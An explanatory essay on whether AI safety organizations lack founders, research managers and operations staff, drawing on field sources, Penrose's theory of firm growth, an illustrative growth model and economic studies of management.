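# The shortage of founders, managers and operations staff in AI safety organizations

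## What is said to be in short supply, and who says so?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that aims to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as the loss of human control over AI systems. Many people in the field believe it has more capable would-be researchers than its organizations can employ. They blame a shortage of founders, managers and operations staff.

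An AI safety organization is a nonprofit, company or public body whose main work is reducing risks from AI. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety teams that do similar research. These large companies provide their teams with payroll, lawyers and offices, so the alleged shortage affects those teams less directly.

### A typical organization

Most AI safety organizations are small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 68 active groups doing technical research in September 2025, with about 620 full-time staff between them, and another 45 groups in policy, governance and advocacy with about 490. The average technical group has about nine people, and more than half of the entries have five or fewer. The count is rough, because its author found groups with an AI search tool and looked at their websites, and the list mixes university laboratories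 and company safety teams with independent organizations.

Grants and donations pay for many AI safety organizations. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Smaller groups work with much less. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out a budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or about $317,000 a person.

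A few organizations have turned to investors. Apollo Research (2026), which tests leading AI models for dangerous behavior, began under a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds a project's money and handles its legal and administrative duties. In January 2026 it announced its move to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Investors are funding its new product team, while philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and research.

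Imagine, then, a nonprofit of 20 people. At Forethought's cost per head it spends about $6.3 million a year. It is large for the field, since only eight of the 70 technical groups in the 2025 list, which includes some that have closed, have 20 staff or more. Its posts might look like this:

| Post | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and chief executive | 1 | Started the organization; is responsible for its direction, money and first hires |
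| Research lead | 2 | Chooses a team's research questions and judges its results |
| Research manager | 1 | Helps researchers plan, finish and communicate projects, and manages several of them |
| Researcher or engineer | 11 | Runs experiments, writes code and papers |
| Communications and policy | 1 | Explains the results to officials and journalists |
| Head of operations | 1 | Builds the systems for hiring, pay, budgeting and planning |
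| Finance and personnel specialist | 1 | Runs payroll, accounts, contracts and visas |
| Program manager | 1 | Runs a summer fellowship and two workshops a year |
| Recruiter | 1 | Finds candidates and organizes hiring rounds |

The balance between research and operations is close to METR's, whose website names 25 technical and seven operations staff.

Research leads and research managers are easy to confuse. In the imagined organization, the research lead decides that the team should study whether one AI model can catch another cheating, and later judges whether the results are convincing. The research manager notices that the experiment is three weeks behind, finds out why, and gets the paper written. One person can do both jobs, and in an organization of five the founder usually does, alongside other work.

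The last four posts in the table are in operations. People in the field divide operations work into hard and soft. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that train and support people entering AI safety, count finance, law and personnel administration as hard operations, and say that experienced professionals can usually do this work without knowing the field. Soft operations covers program management, talent management and general coordination, and for these jobs they ask for "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety, and "mission alignment", meaning commitment to its aims. The finance specialist in the imagined organization does hard operations, the program manager and the recruiter do soft operations, and the head of operations does some of each.

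"Generalist" is a looser term. It refers to non-research staff who manage people, programs or organizations, but its scope can vary even within a single text. Kairos and Constellation include founders among the generalists in their opening summary, then list them separately among the scarce roles. Six of the 20 people in the imagined organization are generalists under a broad definition, including the founder and the research manager, while a narrow definition might cover only the head of operations, the program manager and the recruiter. Readers therefore can't tell from the statement "generalists are scarce" which posts an organization cannot fill.

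### Three shortages

The complaint combines the claims that AI safety has too few founders, too few managers and too few operations staff. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

A field can lack founders and nothing else. Suppose the imagined organization advertises one research post and receives 30 applications from people it would be glad to employ. Its managers have time to spare and its payroll runs without trouble. Donors would pay for a second organization to employ the other 29 applicants, but none of those 29 can or will start one.

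Now suppose that founders are plentiful, ten new organizations open every year, and each founder can supervise four researchers alone. An organization needs other people who can direct and supervise research if it is to reach 20 people. Without them, the field ends up with many organizations of five. The shortage in this case is of managers, a term that can mean research leads, research managers or heads of departments. A person who is good at one of these jobs may be poor at the others.

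An organization can also lack only operations staff. In the imagined organization, both research leads could take on two more people, but the founder spends the week on visas, the lease and the annual audit, and nobody has time to run a hiring round.

Easing one of these shortages can worsen another, because the same person may suit several of the posts. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 guide for experienced managers, tells readers who know the field and have helped an organization grow that they may also be well suited to founding one. If one of them does so, an existing organization loses a possible head of operations. A particular employer can still hire well despite a shortage across the field. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the organization hired an experienced chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder, among others, between March and June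 2026.

These three claims usually come with a stronger one, that the lack of founders, managers or operations staff is what limits how many researchers the field can employ. People in the field call such a shortage a "bottleneck". The argument about founders is that without one, an organization and its research jobs would never exist. On managers, MATS, a large program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, concluded from interviews in late 2025 that organizations cannot take on more junior people because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. On operations, Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, argues that a vacancy for head of operations can keep an organization from hiring several more researchers.

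A shortage alone does not prove this stronger claim. Suppose the imagined organization hires four researchers and no more operations staff. Invoices go out late and the founder works weekends, but four more researchers have jobs. If the organization cannot pay their salaries, even an excellent new head of operations will not get them hired, except perhaps by raising the money.

### Who has made the claim

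An early claim of a shortage was about operations. In March 2018, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, published the review now called *Operations management in high-impact organisations*. Its original title, preserved in the organization's podcast episode *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism*, was "Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism". The claim covered organizations across effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Some of them worked on AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The review drew on a survey of the movement's leaders and on 12 people who had worked in operations, many of them in senior posts. These 12 people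 knew the work well, but they were also describing the importance of their own profession.

80,000 Hours still makes a version of the claim, but its 2026 guide narrows the shortage to senior posts in AI safety, such as chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and directors of operations. By then the organization was also finding candidates for employers. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, reports 187 searches for 79 organizations in a single quarter. 80,000 Hours can learn a good deal from this work about which posts are hard to fill, but it also has a reason to want more people to consider them.

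Marius Hobbhahn shifted attention to founders with *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023). He argued that existing organizations were turning away people who could do useful work, and suggested that few people combine the skill to build an organization with the technical judgment to steer its research. He rejected the claim that operations staff were scarce. He had worried about finding them before starting Apollo Research, he wrote, but "Now I'm not worried anymore." He called his piece biased because he had just founded an organization and so believed there was a gap to fill. He was also asking funders to pay for new organizations like his. His remark about operations still deserves some weight, because he had recently had to find such staff and was not using a shortage to excuse a slow start.

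MATS, which works from Berkeley and London, supplied much of the vocabulary that others now use. Its recruitment page, *Join our team*, describes AI risk as the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problem". In May 2024 it published a study of what technical safety teams wanted from new staff, which sorted people into three types: Connectors, who create new research directions; Iterators, who quickly run many experiments within directions set by others; and Amplifiers, who manage, communicate and enlarge the work of others. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, says in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Connectors often found organizations and that Amplifiers help research teams grow. In the imagined organization, the founder and research leads would probably be Connectors, most of the 11 researchers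 Iterators, and the research manager an Amplifier. MATS's own research managers call themselves Amplifiers.

These types describe what a person is good at, while the posts in the table describe duties, so not every post matches a type. The finance specialist, for example, fits none of the three. An employer's request for more Amplifiers is therefore some evidence of demand for managers and program staff, but almost none of demand for accountants.

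In November 2025, Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status than people who start organizations or do field-building (recruiting, training, placing and supporting others). He named training programs and founders as "the primary constraints" on growth. He declared a conflict of interest, as a founder and field-builder himself, and said that his opinions had less support than he would like. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he mentions that he has helped to found or advise several other AI safety startups, including the London Initiative for Safe AI. However, most of the people MATS trains are researchers, so arguing that researchers are not the scarce input does not obviously benefit its main program.

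Kidd measures the shortage against a target of making the field ten to a hundred times larger within eight years, which would require growth of 33 to 78 percent a year. Staff numbers at technical organizations had been growing by 21 percent a year according to the 2025 count, which would make the field less than five times larger over the same period. Someone who doubts that rapid growth would do much good, as one commenter under his post did at length, can accept all his facts and still see a much smaller shortage.

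In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation extended the claim to nearly every kind of generalist, from program managers and recruiters to chiefs of staff and founders. They based it on two years of running training programs, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They estimated that roughly 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven fellowships for other kinds of work would train about 300. In the same post, they invited applications to the Generator Residency, a three-month program they had created to address the shortage by training 15 to 30 aspiring generalists.

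The people describing the shortage are not independent of one another. Zurek warns that her review relies heavily on a few prolific sources, especially Kidd and MATS. Kidd also commented on her draft, guided the MATS interviews of late 2025 and shared data for the 2025 count of organizations. Zurek entered the field through a fellowship for field-builders and welcomes the Generator Residency. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, where the people who know most about hiring are the ones who recruit, train and place staff. As a result, five or six publications with the same complaint may rest on far fewer separate observations.

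## How would a lack of managers keep researchers from being hired?

The imagined organization of 20 has two research leads, one research manager and 11 researchers. "Manager" here covers both research leads and research managers. Suppose a donor offers to pay for six more researchers, and 30 good people apply. According to the claim about managers, the organization may sensibly hire only one or two of the applicants, or nobody, and leave the rest of the money unspent.

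### From a full week to an empty post

Suppose a research lead spends three hours a week on each researcher, reviewing results, reading drafts and deciding which experiments to stop. Five researchers take up 15 hours, and the lead also has to talk to funders, read applications and do their own research. The number of people a manager directly supervises is called the span of control. If it grows too large, researchers wait longer for decisions, and a mistaken experiment may run for weeks before anyone notices.

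A new researcher takes more of a lead's time than an established one. Somebody has to set the work test and hold the interviews, and the new researcher has to learn the team's code and its view of which results would matter. If this doubles the lead's hours per researcher from three to six a week for the first few months, two new researchers take up 12 hours of the lead's week.

The organization could look for another manager, but each option has a drawback. Promoting a good researcher takes them away from research, and the new manager needs practice and advice from an experienced manager, who is already short of time. Recruiting from another AI safety organization leaves that organization with the vacancy. A manager from outside the field has to learn it, and 80,000 Hours reports that many staff feel too busy with urgent work to spend extra time on training. If nobody trains new managers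 this year, the organization will have the same problem next year.

An employer short of managers hires only people who need little supervision, as MATS heard in its interviews, and rejects others who could do useful work, including some of the people Hobbhahn had in mind in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. Higher salaries might eventually persuade more people to become managers, but in the short run they mostly determine which organization gets the existing ones.

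### Penrose's theory of growth

The economist Edith Penrose made a general version of this argument in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She asked what limits how fast a firm can grow, rather than how large it can become, and concluded that its existing managers do. She described a management team as people with experience of working together, which a firm cannot buy. *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)* (Mahoney, 2009) repeats her remark that a firm needs its existing managers even to greet new staff, let alone instruct them.

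Tan and Mahoney (2007) explain her reasoning in more detail in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*. Experienced managers have to know and approve a firm's plans, so the firm can only carry out as many at once as those managers have time for. New managers learn the job by working beside experienced ones, which also limits how quickly the firm can add them. If a firm expands too fast, its current work gets worse and its managers have no time to train the people it needs for the next expansion.

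This limit loosens with time. Recruits gain experience, routines replace some decisions, and managers who have finished one expansion become free for another. Penrose thought this spare capacity pushes firms to look for new things to do. Her theory suggests that firms grow in bursts followed by pauses, and economists call the slowdown after a burst the Penrose effect.

Penrose meant managers' knowledge of a particular firm. AI safety organizations also expect managers to know the field, which makes outside recruitment harder than in her account. But she was describing how a single firm grows, and a field can also grow by adding organizations, as long as somebody can lead and staff them.

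### Does the Penrose effect exist?

Tan and Mahoney called the earlier tests "supportive, but not robust". Two of the American studies they cite found that firms grew faster by franchising than by opening their own outlets, which need more of the parent firm's managers.

In the largest tests, researchers checked whether firms that hire quickly in one year hire more slowly in the next. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, found this pattern in Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996. Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated the analysis on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019 and found a stronger effect. Other things being equal, a Dutch firm that grew 10 percentage points faster in one year grew about 4 points slower in the next, compared with about 1 point in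 the published Swedish results. The slowdown was about 5 points for firms with fewer than 11 employees and 3 points for larger ones, which matters for AI safety because most organizations in the field are small.

However, these figures count employees and don't directly measure how busy the managers were. A firm may also slow down because it has already taken its easiest opportunities, according to both papers. Lockett and colleagues thought that finding new opportunities might be a greater challenge for modern firms than building up management.

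Tan and Mahoney tested the role of managers more directly by comparing growth in the first three years with growth in the next three for 118 Japanese manufacturing investments in the United States. Companies that initially staffed their American operation with a larger share of people from Japan were better at sustaining fast growth, which fits the idea that experienced staff train newcomers. But for an investment with an average share of such staff, fast early growth went with slightly faster growth later, whereas a general Penrose effect would have made later growth slower. Fast early growth went with slower later growth where experienced staff were few or the market was unpredictable.

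Geroski (2005) argued more broadly that a managerial limit is hard to reconcile with studies that found company growth to be very nearly random. If firms regularly had to pause after expanding, last year's growth would help to predict this year's. The Dutch analysis compares each firm with its own usual growth, which can reveal pauses that comparisons between firms hide, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest that slower growth often follows a year of rapid growth, but they give little reason to believe in a fixed maximum rate.

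*Does Management Matter?*, a study of Indian textile firms by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, found that better management practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year and led firms to open more plants within three years. The researchers also asked why well-run firms had not driven badly run ones out of business. In every firm they studied, members of the owning family held all the senior posts, so the number of adult men in the family limited the firm's growth. One owner told the researchers that he could not expand because he had "no sons, no brothers", according to IGC (2011), a policy brief on the research.

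India presumably had other people who could run a textile plant, but too few whom the owners would put in charge. Something similar may be true of AI safety. An organization may be wise to require knowledge of the field and commitment to its aims, but this is partly a choice, and it leaves fewer candidates than asking only for good managers would.

### How fast could the field grow?

A small calculation shows how such a limit could work across a whole field. It is purely illustrative, and all its inputs are invented.

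Suppose the field has 100 managers who each supervise five researchers, for a total of 500 research posts. Each year, 8 percent of the researchers become able managers. This adds 40 managers, a 40 percent increase, so the number of research posts can also grow by 40 percent. If 10 of the original managers leave during the year, the increase is 30 percent.

| | At the start | After a year, if no managers leave | After a year, if 10 managers leave |
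|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 100 | 140 | 130 |
| Research posts they can supervise | 500 | 700 | 650 |
| Original researchers still doing research | 500 | 460 | 460 |
| Vacancies for new researchers | 0 | 240 | 190 |

The yearly growth rate is the span of control times the share of researchers who become managers, minus the share of managers who leave. With a span of five, this is 5 × 8% − 10% = 30%. This rate is a maximum, since the field may also lack money or suitable applicants. Any applicants beyond the 190 vacancies in the last column are not hired, however able they are.

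The result depends heavily on the span:

| Span of control | Yearly growth if no managers leave | Yearly growth if 10% leave | Size after eight years if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 14% | 2.9 times larger |
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 8.2 times larger |
| 8 | 64% | 54% | 32 times larger |

Kidd's target of making the field ten to a hundred times larger in eight years is achievable if each manager supervises eight people, but not if each supervises three. Raising the number from five to eight would also open 300 positions immediately, without training any new managers.

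But the table assumes that researchers learn to manage equally fast whether their manager has three researchers or eight. If a manager with eight researchers has less time to teach each one, the share who become managers might fall from 8 to 5 percent. Growth before departures would then be 8 × 5%, or 40 percent, the same as with five researchers per manager.

#### Managers from outside

If the field also recruits ten managers a year from elsewhere, with a span of five and ten managers leaving, it ends the year with 140 managers instead of 130, and growth returns to 40 percent. The training Penrose describes reduces this growth a little. If each outsider takes as much of the existing managers' time in the first year as one researcher would, the field can support 690 posts that year instead of 700.

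Doubling in a single year would be much harder. The field would need 70 managers from outside, who would make up more than a third of all its managers, and training them would take time that could have gone to 70 researchers.

In the Dutch study, Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions slowed a firm's own hiring in the following year but raised it two to four years later. A firm that buys another usually gets some of its managers too, so this result hints that managers brought in from outside help only after a delay.

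Some skills are easier to hire from outside. *Improving business practices and the boundary of the entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2020) reports an experiment with small firms in Nigeria that compared training owners in finance and marketing with giving them access to people who already had those skills. Over two years, sales and profits grew more in firms that hired a skilled worker or paid an outside professional than in firms whose owners were trained. Finance and marketing are closer to hard operations than to supervising research, so the result is better evidence that organizations can bring in help with payroll than that they can bring in research leads.

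Some organizations plan to grow faster than 40 percent a year. MATS's job advertisement *Head of People* describes a plan to go from 45 to more than 90 employees in a year, with a new chief operating officer and a new head of personnel arriving at about the same time. 80,000 Hours mentions a nonprofit, possibly the same one, that intends to grow from about 40 employees to about 80. The field as a whole could still be limited to slower growth, because one employer can recruit managers from the others. The calculation also does not cover the many MATS staff who run programs instead of doing research.

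#### New organizations

So far, every new manager has gone straight to supervising researchers. A new organization also needs people to run it, even if it has few researchers.

In the earlier case, 40 researchers become managers and ten existing managers leave, so 30 people are available for expansion. In existing organizations they could supervise 150 more researchers, and the field would grow by 30 percent. Now assume that all the growth takes place in new organizations, each with ten researchers, two supervisors and a founder who is fully occupied with direction, money and hiring. The 30 people are then enough for ten organizations with 100 research posts, and the field grows by 20 percent. If each organization also needs a head of operations from the same group, they are enough for seven organizations with 70 posts, and growth falls to about 14 percent.

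This exaggerates the loss when founders supervise researchers themselves. Founding may also attract people who would never manage a team for someone else. But if founders and managers come from the same small group, starting organizations does not avoid a shortage of managers.

### MATS's growth figures

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that applications to mentor at MATS are growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, and applications to participate are growing faster still. The number of researchers working in the field is growing by a factor of only 1.25 a year.

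If these rates held for four years, mentor applications would grow to about 5.1 times their starting number, and the number of working researchers to about 2.4 times. There would then be about twice as many mentor applications per working researcher as there are now. The gap would widen even more for participants.

The illustrative model can easily produce those rates, but it can produce many others too. If each manager supervises five researchers and 10 percent of managers leave each year, the field grows by 25 percent a year when 7 percent of researchers become managers, and by 30 percent when 8 percent do. Nobody could tell 7 percent from 8 percent by impression, so the match is not evidence that a lack of managers holds the field back. A lack of money or suitable applicants could also produce 25 percent growth.

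The mentor figures also seem to conflict with the claim that supervisors are scarce, because applications to supervise are growing twice as fast as the number of working researchers. In the comments under his post, Kidd says that MATS accepted every mentor who applied for its summer 2022 program but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Perhaps many of the rejected applicants were not good enough. Supervising someone for a few months within a training program is also a much smaller commitment than employing them. Even so, part of the limit may be how many mentors and participants MATS itself can take.

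Applications from participants are an even weaker measure of how many people organizations could employ. The same person can apply to several programs and reapply the next year, and a better-known program attracts more people who are only slightly interested. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025 (about 7 percent of those who completed every stage). Competition for places has increased, but these rates do not measure how many rejected applicants could do a research job well.

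People disagree even about the quality of the participants MATS accepts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on Kidd's post that the typical participant had become worse over several cohorts and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a programming test had all improved. They may both be right, since Kidd's measures mostly concern technical research and Habryka cares more about understanding the wider problem. An employer who needs people to run experiments will therefore consider more applicants employable than one who needs people to choose which experiments to run.

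### When more managers would not help

The argument fails if new researchers need little supervision. Someone who can choose a good question, run the experiments and notice their own mistakes might need an hour a week from a research lead instead of three. A lead could then work with many more people. But such researchers are usually senior, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists senior researchers among the people the field lacks. An organization that relies more on independent researchers also does less for the beginners who are looking for jobs.

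Managers may also have time to spare. Penrose expected this between expansions, and Lockett and colleagues point out that a firm that has grown slowly may have more managers than it currently needs. Some of the larger organizations in MATS's interviews had room for more people but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers, so another manager would not have helped them. An organization whose leads have free hours should be able to hire soon after it receives money or permission, while one whose leads are fully occupied will leave new money unspent or spend it on badly supervised work.

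Finally, the field may have too few projects worth staffing. Penrose wrote about manufacturers in the 1950s, when demand was growing quickly, and assumed that firms would not run out of opportunities. Kidd makes a similar assumption about AI safety. He lists several research areas that he thinks could absorb many more people, including AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people who join the field tend to drift from important problems to easier ones that do not matter.

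If the commenter is right, more supervision would create more jobs but not much more useful research. Kidd suggests that a shortage of ideas would call for prizes and programs that develop new research directions. Such a shortage would also make research leads with good ideas more valuable than research managers.

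## What do research managers do, and who can do it well?

Hiring a research manager frees a research lead only from the tasks the manager can take over. In the imagined organization, two researchers are studying whether one AI model can catch another cheating. Some of the tasks involved in managing their project need much more research skill than others.

### The work

The research lead chooses the question. Somebody then has to turn it into a project that two people can finish in four months, by deciding which models to test, what counts as cheating and what result would show that the idea has failed. Mistakes at this stage can waste all four months. Cameron Holmes, a research manager at MATS in 2025, warns in *About my Job* that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a researcher to run uninformative experiments.

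Once the project is under way, someone meets the researchers each week to discuss their results and agree on what to do next. At MATS, a mentor directs the research and by default meets each participant for 30 minutes a week. According to *Advice for budding research managers*, by another MATS research manager, the mentor and participant discuss only the research, and the research manager helps with everything else, from job applications to sleep. Holmes met each participant for about 30 minutes a week and spent about another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts. Participants therefore got roughly three times as much time from the research manager as from the mentor. Much of this coaching would not have happened without a research manager, so not all of that time was saved for the mentor.

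In *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders*, a writer who signs as Austin advises managers to limit feedback to the most important points at any one time, because people can absorb only so much. Austin also recommends explaining the purpose of a task and leaving the method open, so that researchers can adapt when the plan fails.

Researchers also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with science. The two researchers in the example may lack computing time, need advice from someone who has built a similar test, or be waiting for the research lead to choose between two designs. A research manager can get the computing time, find the adviser and press the lead to decide without knowing which design is better.

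Deciding when to stop a project takes more research skill. Suppose that after two months the monitoring model still misses most of the cheating. The researchers may need two more weeks to fix a fault in their code, or the idea may be wrong. A manager who can't tell which is the case can at least warn someone with the skill to judge. MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2025) lists a weekly meeting with a director to report participants and projects at risk. Austin describes poor managers who discourage such warnings by rewarding people for reporting that a project is going to plan, even when it isn't.

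A line manager, the person formally responsible for an employee's performance and pay, usually handles hiring and dismissal. Research managers at MATS do less of this than managers of permanent staff because MATS participants join only for a limited time.

Managers also have to protect researchers' time, including from their own demands. Austin describes a technical manager whose team dislikes having to write down their goals every morning, report on them every evening and prepare slides for a weekly meeting. Yet Holmes lists daily check-ins among the services a research manager can offer, and says that participants' needs vary widely, so a routine that annoys one researcher can help another.

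In the imagined organization, the work might divide like this:

| Task | Research lead | Research manager | Line manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and scoping a project | Picks the question and method | Turns them into a plan with dates | Agrees how much staff time it gets |
| Weekly supervision | Discusses results and next experiments | Follows up on goals and obstacles | Discusses workload and career |
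| Stopping a project | Decides | Warns that it is in trouble | Finds the researchers other work |
| Hiring | Judges research ability | Helps the new person settle in | Makes the offer |
| Dismissal | Judges the quality of the research | Reports what help the person has had | Decides |

With only 20 staff, the research lead would probably be the line manager too.

### One title, several jobs

MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), another job advertisement, lists the main duties as talking to participants and mentors, commenting on papers and making sure that each project has a workable plan. Research managers may specialize in theory, engineering, management or communication. In a self-assessment, Holmes once divided 15 points among the skills the job needs, giving six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching. Colleagues divided the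 points very differently.

A senior research manager at MATS initially leads three or four others, and MATS expects the team to support 20 to 64 participants. With four research managers, that is five to 16 participants each. They can support so many because the mentors direct the research. One writer who advises new research managers prefers to call the job "research coach".

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, gives its research manager a different role. According to its 2026 job advertisement, *Open Position*, the center's affiliated researchers have no line manager, so the research manager is their main source of regular support. The center wants someone who knows enough to engage usefully with the affiliates' work, but it does not require deep previous involvement in the subject.

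AI companies may want a different background in their managers. A comment under *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS study, includes a hiring notice from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In April 2024, the team called managers its most important hires and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. It had found the post hard to fill because it wanted someone with experience in a research or engineering environment.

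### Does a manager need to be a strong researcher?

Suppose the researchers in the example report that their monitoring model now catches 95 percent of the cheating. A manager with research experience might ask whether the test cases were too easy, or whether the monitor had been trained on them. Without that experience, a manager might accept the result and move on to the next milestone, and the team could then spend another month building on a false result.

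Research judgment also makes a manager's criticism more useful. A manager needs some knowledge of the subject to see that a draft answers the wrong question, and one who has run experiments is more likely to know whether a week's delay is normal.

One argument for management experience is that researchers lose time when they have too many goals, avoid a difficult conversation with a colleague or put off writing. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that great research managers often don't need to be great researchers, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well. The article draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, which regularly hires research managers and has mentors to supply the research judgment.

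Holmes's career supports this argument. Holmes studied aerospace engineering, then spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. Holmes says that a deep technical understanding of a participant's work was not always necessary, and that simply asking about priorities, collaborators and doubts often helped. But in reply to a reader's question, Holmes recommended that would-be research managers check whether they have a broad understanding of the research field and an interest in keeping up with it.

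Practitioners interviewed in 2026 disagreed about how long it takes a research manager to understand the research well enough. One argued that a strong project manager who did not already know something about it would struggle. Another thought that a newcomer could learn enough in weeks and that seniority mattered more. Most interviewees worked in field-building or governance, so they may have had less experience judging technical results.

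Employers' requirements vary too. MATS asks research managers for two to five years' experience, which can be entirely in project management, people management or mentoring, along with familiarity with the basic ideas of AI risk. For a senior research manager, it wants at least three years of management and two in a technical industry. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs a research fellowship, suggests in *CBAI is hiring research managers* that the job could suit people from research coordination, teaching or program management.

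Much of this disagreement comes from people describing different jobs. At MATS, a participant has a mentor as well as a research manager, and the mentor may notice if a result is misleading. Someone with no research experience is a much riskier choice in an organization where the research manager is the only person who regularly looks at the work. The need to judge research also limits how far research managers can relieve a shortage of research leads. A former project manager can take over a lead's scheduling, coaching and paperwork, but the lead still needs time to judge the results.

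### Evidence from other workplaces

#### How much a good manager adds

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) measured how much managers affect their workers' output at a large American service company. A computer recorded the daily output of 23,878 workers under 1,940 bosses between 2006 and 2010. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the researchers could compare the same person's output under different bosses.

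The average worker completed 10.3 transactions an hour. A boss in the top tenth raised each worker's output by about 1.3 transactions an hour more than a boss in the bottom tenth did, according to NBER's *The Value of Bosses*, a summary of the study. For a typical team of nine, the difference is 11.7 transactions an hour, slightly more than one more average worker would have added. A year after a worker moved to another boss, only about a quarter of the previous boss's effect remained.

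Lazear and colleagues also modeled how a boss's help spreads across a team. A boss of quality *d* with a team of *N* people adds *d*/*N*^θ to each person's output. If the help is like a lecture, θ is 0 and everyone gets the full benefit. If it is like individual tutoring, θ is 1, so each person gets a smaller share as the team grows and the boss's total contribution stays the same.

Supervising research is probably similar to tutoring, because comments on one person's experiment rarely help the rest of the team. If so, giving an excellent research manager a larger team would add little.

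The company's bosses mostly taught and motivated people doing a repetitive task, which resembles the coaching side of research management. But they did not choose the tasks, and much of a research group's success depends on choosing the right question. A research group also can't count its output every day. The study is therefore good evidence that coaching can matter, but provides little evidence about the value of research judgment.

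#### Bringing in outside managers

The experiment with Indian textile firms is more relevant to whether outsiders can help. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes it and what happened afterwards. The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 firms and 38 standard practices, such as reviewing defects every day. Consultants with business or engineering degrees spent a month assessing each plant and recommending changes. In a randomly chosen group of firms, they then stayed another four months to help carry out the recommendations.

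The plants that got the extra help increased their use of the practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points for those that got only advice. The plants with extra help also raised their output by 9.4 percent relative to the others, because they produced less faulty cloth and their machines were idle less often. This suggests that a research manager who works with a team for months will change the team's practices more than an adviser who leaves a list of recommendations.

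When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants that had received the extra help were using 46 percent of the practices, down from 60 percent at the end of the experiment but well above the original 25 percent. Plants were more likely to have dropped a practice if they had changed managers or their directors were busy, which suggests that good routines need someone with the time to maintain them.

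These firms had about 270 employees on average and could count faulty cloth, but a small research group could still borrow some of their habits. Before the experiment, 93 percent of the plants that later received the extra help recorded defects, but only 29 percent checked the records daily. A research group may likewise log every failed experiment without anyone looking for a pattern. The consultants' success does not show that an outsider could decide which experiments are worth running.

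#### Promoting the best performer

In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Benson, Li and Shue studied what happens when firms turn their best performers into managers. The Peter Principle is the idea that organizations promote people who are good at their current job, even if others would make better managers. The researchers followed 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011, and 1,553 of those workers became managers. They measured each manager's quality by how much the team's sales improved.

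In a shorter article about the study, Benson and colleagues report that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15 percent more likely to be promoted in any given month. But among workers who became managers, those who had sold twice as much before promotion contributed 7.5 percent less to their team's sales.

This does not mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager. If a firm promotes top sellers regardless of their promise as managers, but promotes weak sellers only when they show unusual promise, the weak sellers it promotes will be better managers on average. To test whether firms did this, the researchers looked at workers who were promoted only because their firm was promoting unusually many people that month. Among these borderline cases too, the better sellers made worse managers.

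The researchers estimated that managers would have been 30 percent better, by the same measure, if firms had chosen them only for their ability to manage. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but firms did not consistently favor them for promotion.

Skill at the original job probably matters more for research managers than for sales managers, because a research manager may have to work out whether a result is real, while a sales manager rarely has to check whether a sale is. All the managers in the study had also been sales workers, so it doesn't show how an outsider would have done. For an AI safety organization, the study is most useful for choosing managers from among its own researchers. Someone who often improves colleagues' papers may be a better choice than the person with the best papers.

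#### Scientific laboratories

Studies of laboratories cover more similar work, but they separate management from research ability less clearly. The economist Pierre Azoulay and others examined what happened after 112 leading life scientists died suddenly, as he explains in The Scientist's *Q&A*. Sudden deaths are useful here because they are unlikely to be related to how well the scientists' collaborators were doing. The collaborators' productivity fell by 5 to 8 percent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Measure for Measure* (2010). This supports the case for research judgment, but the collaborators were not necessarily staff, and they may have lost ideas rather than supervision.

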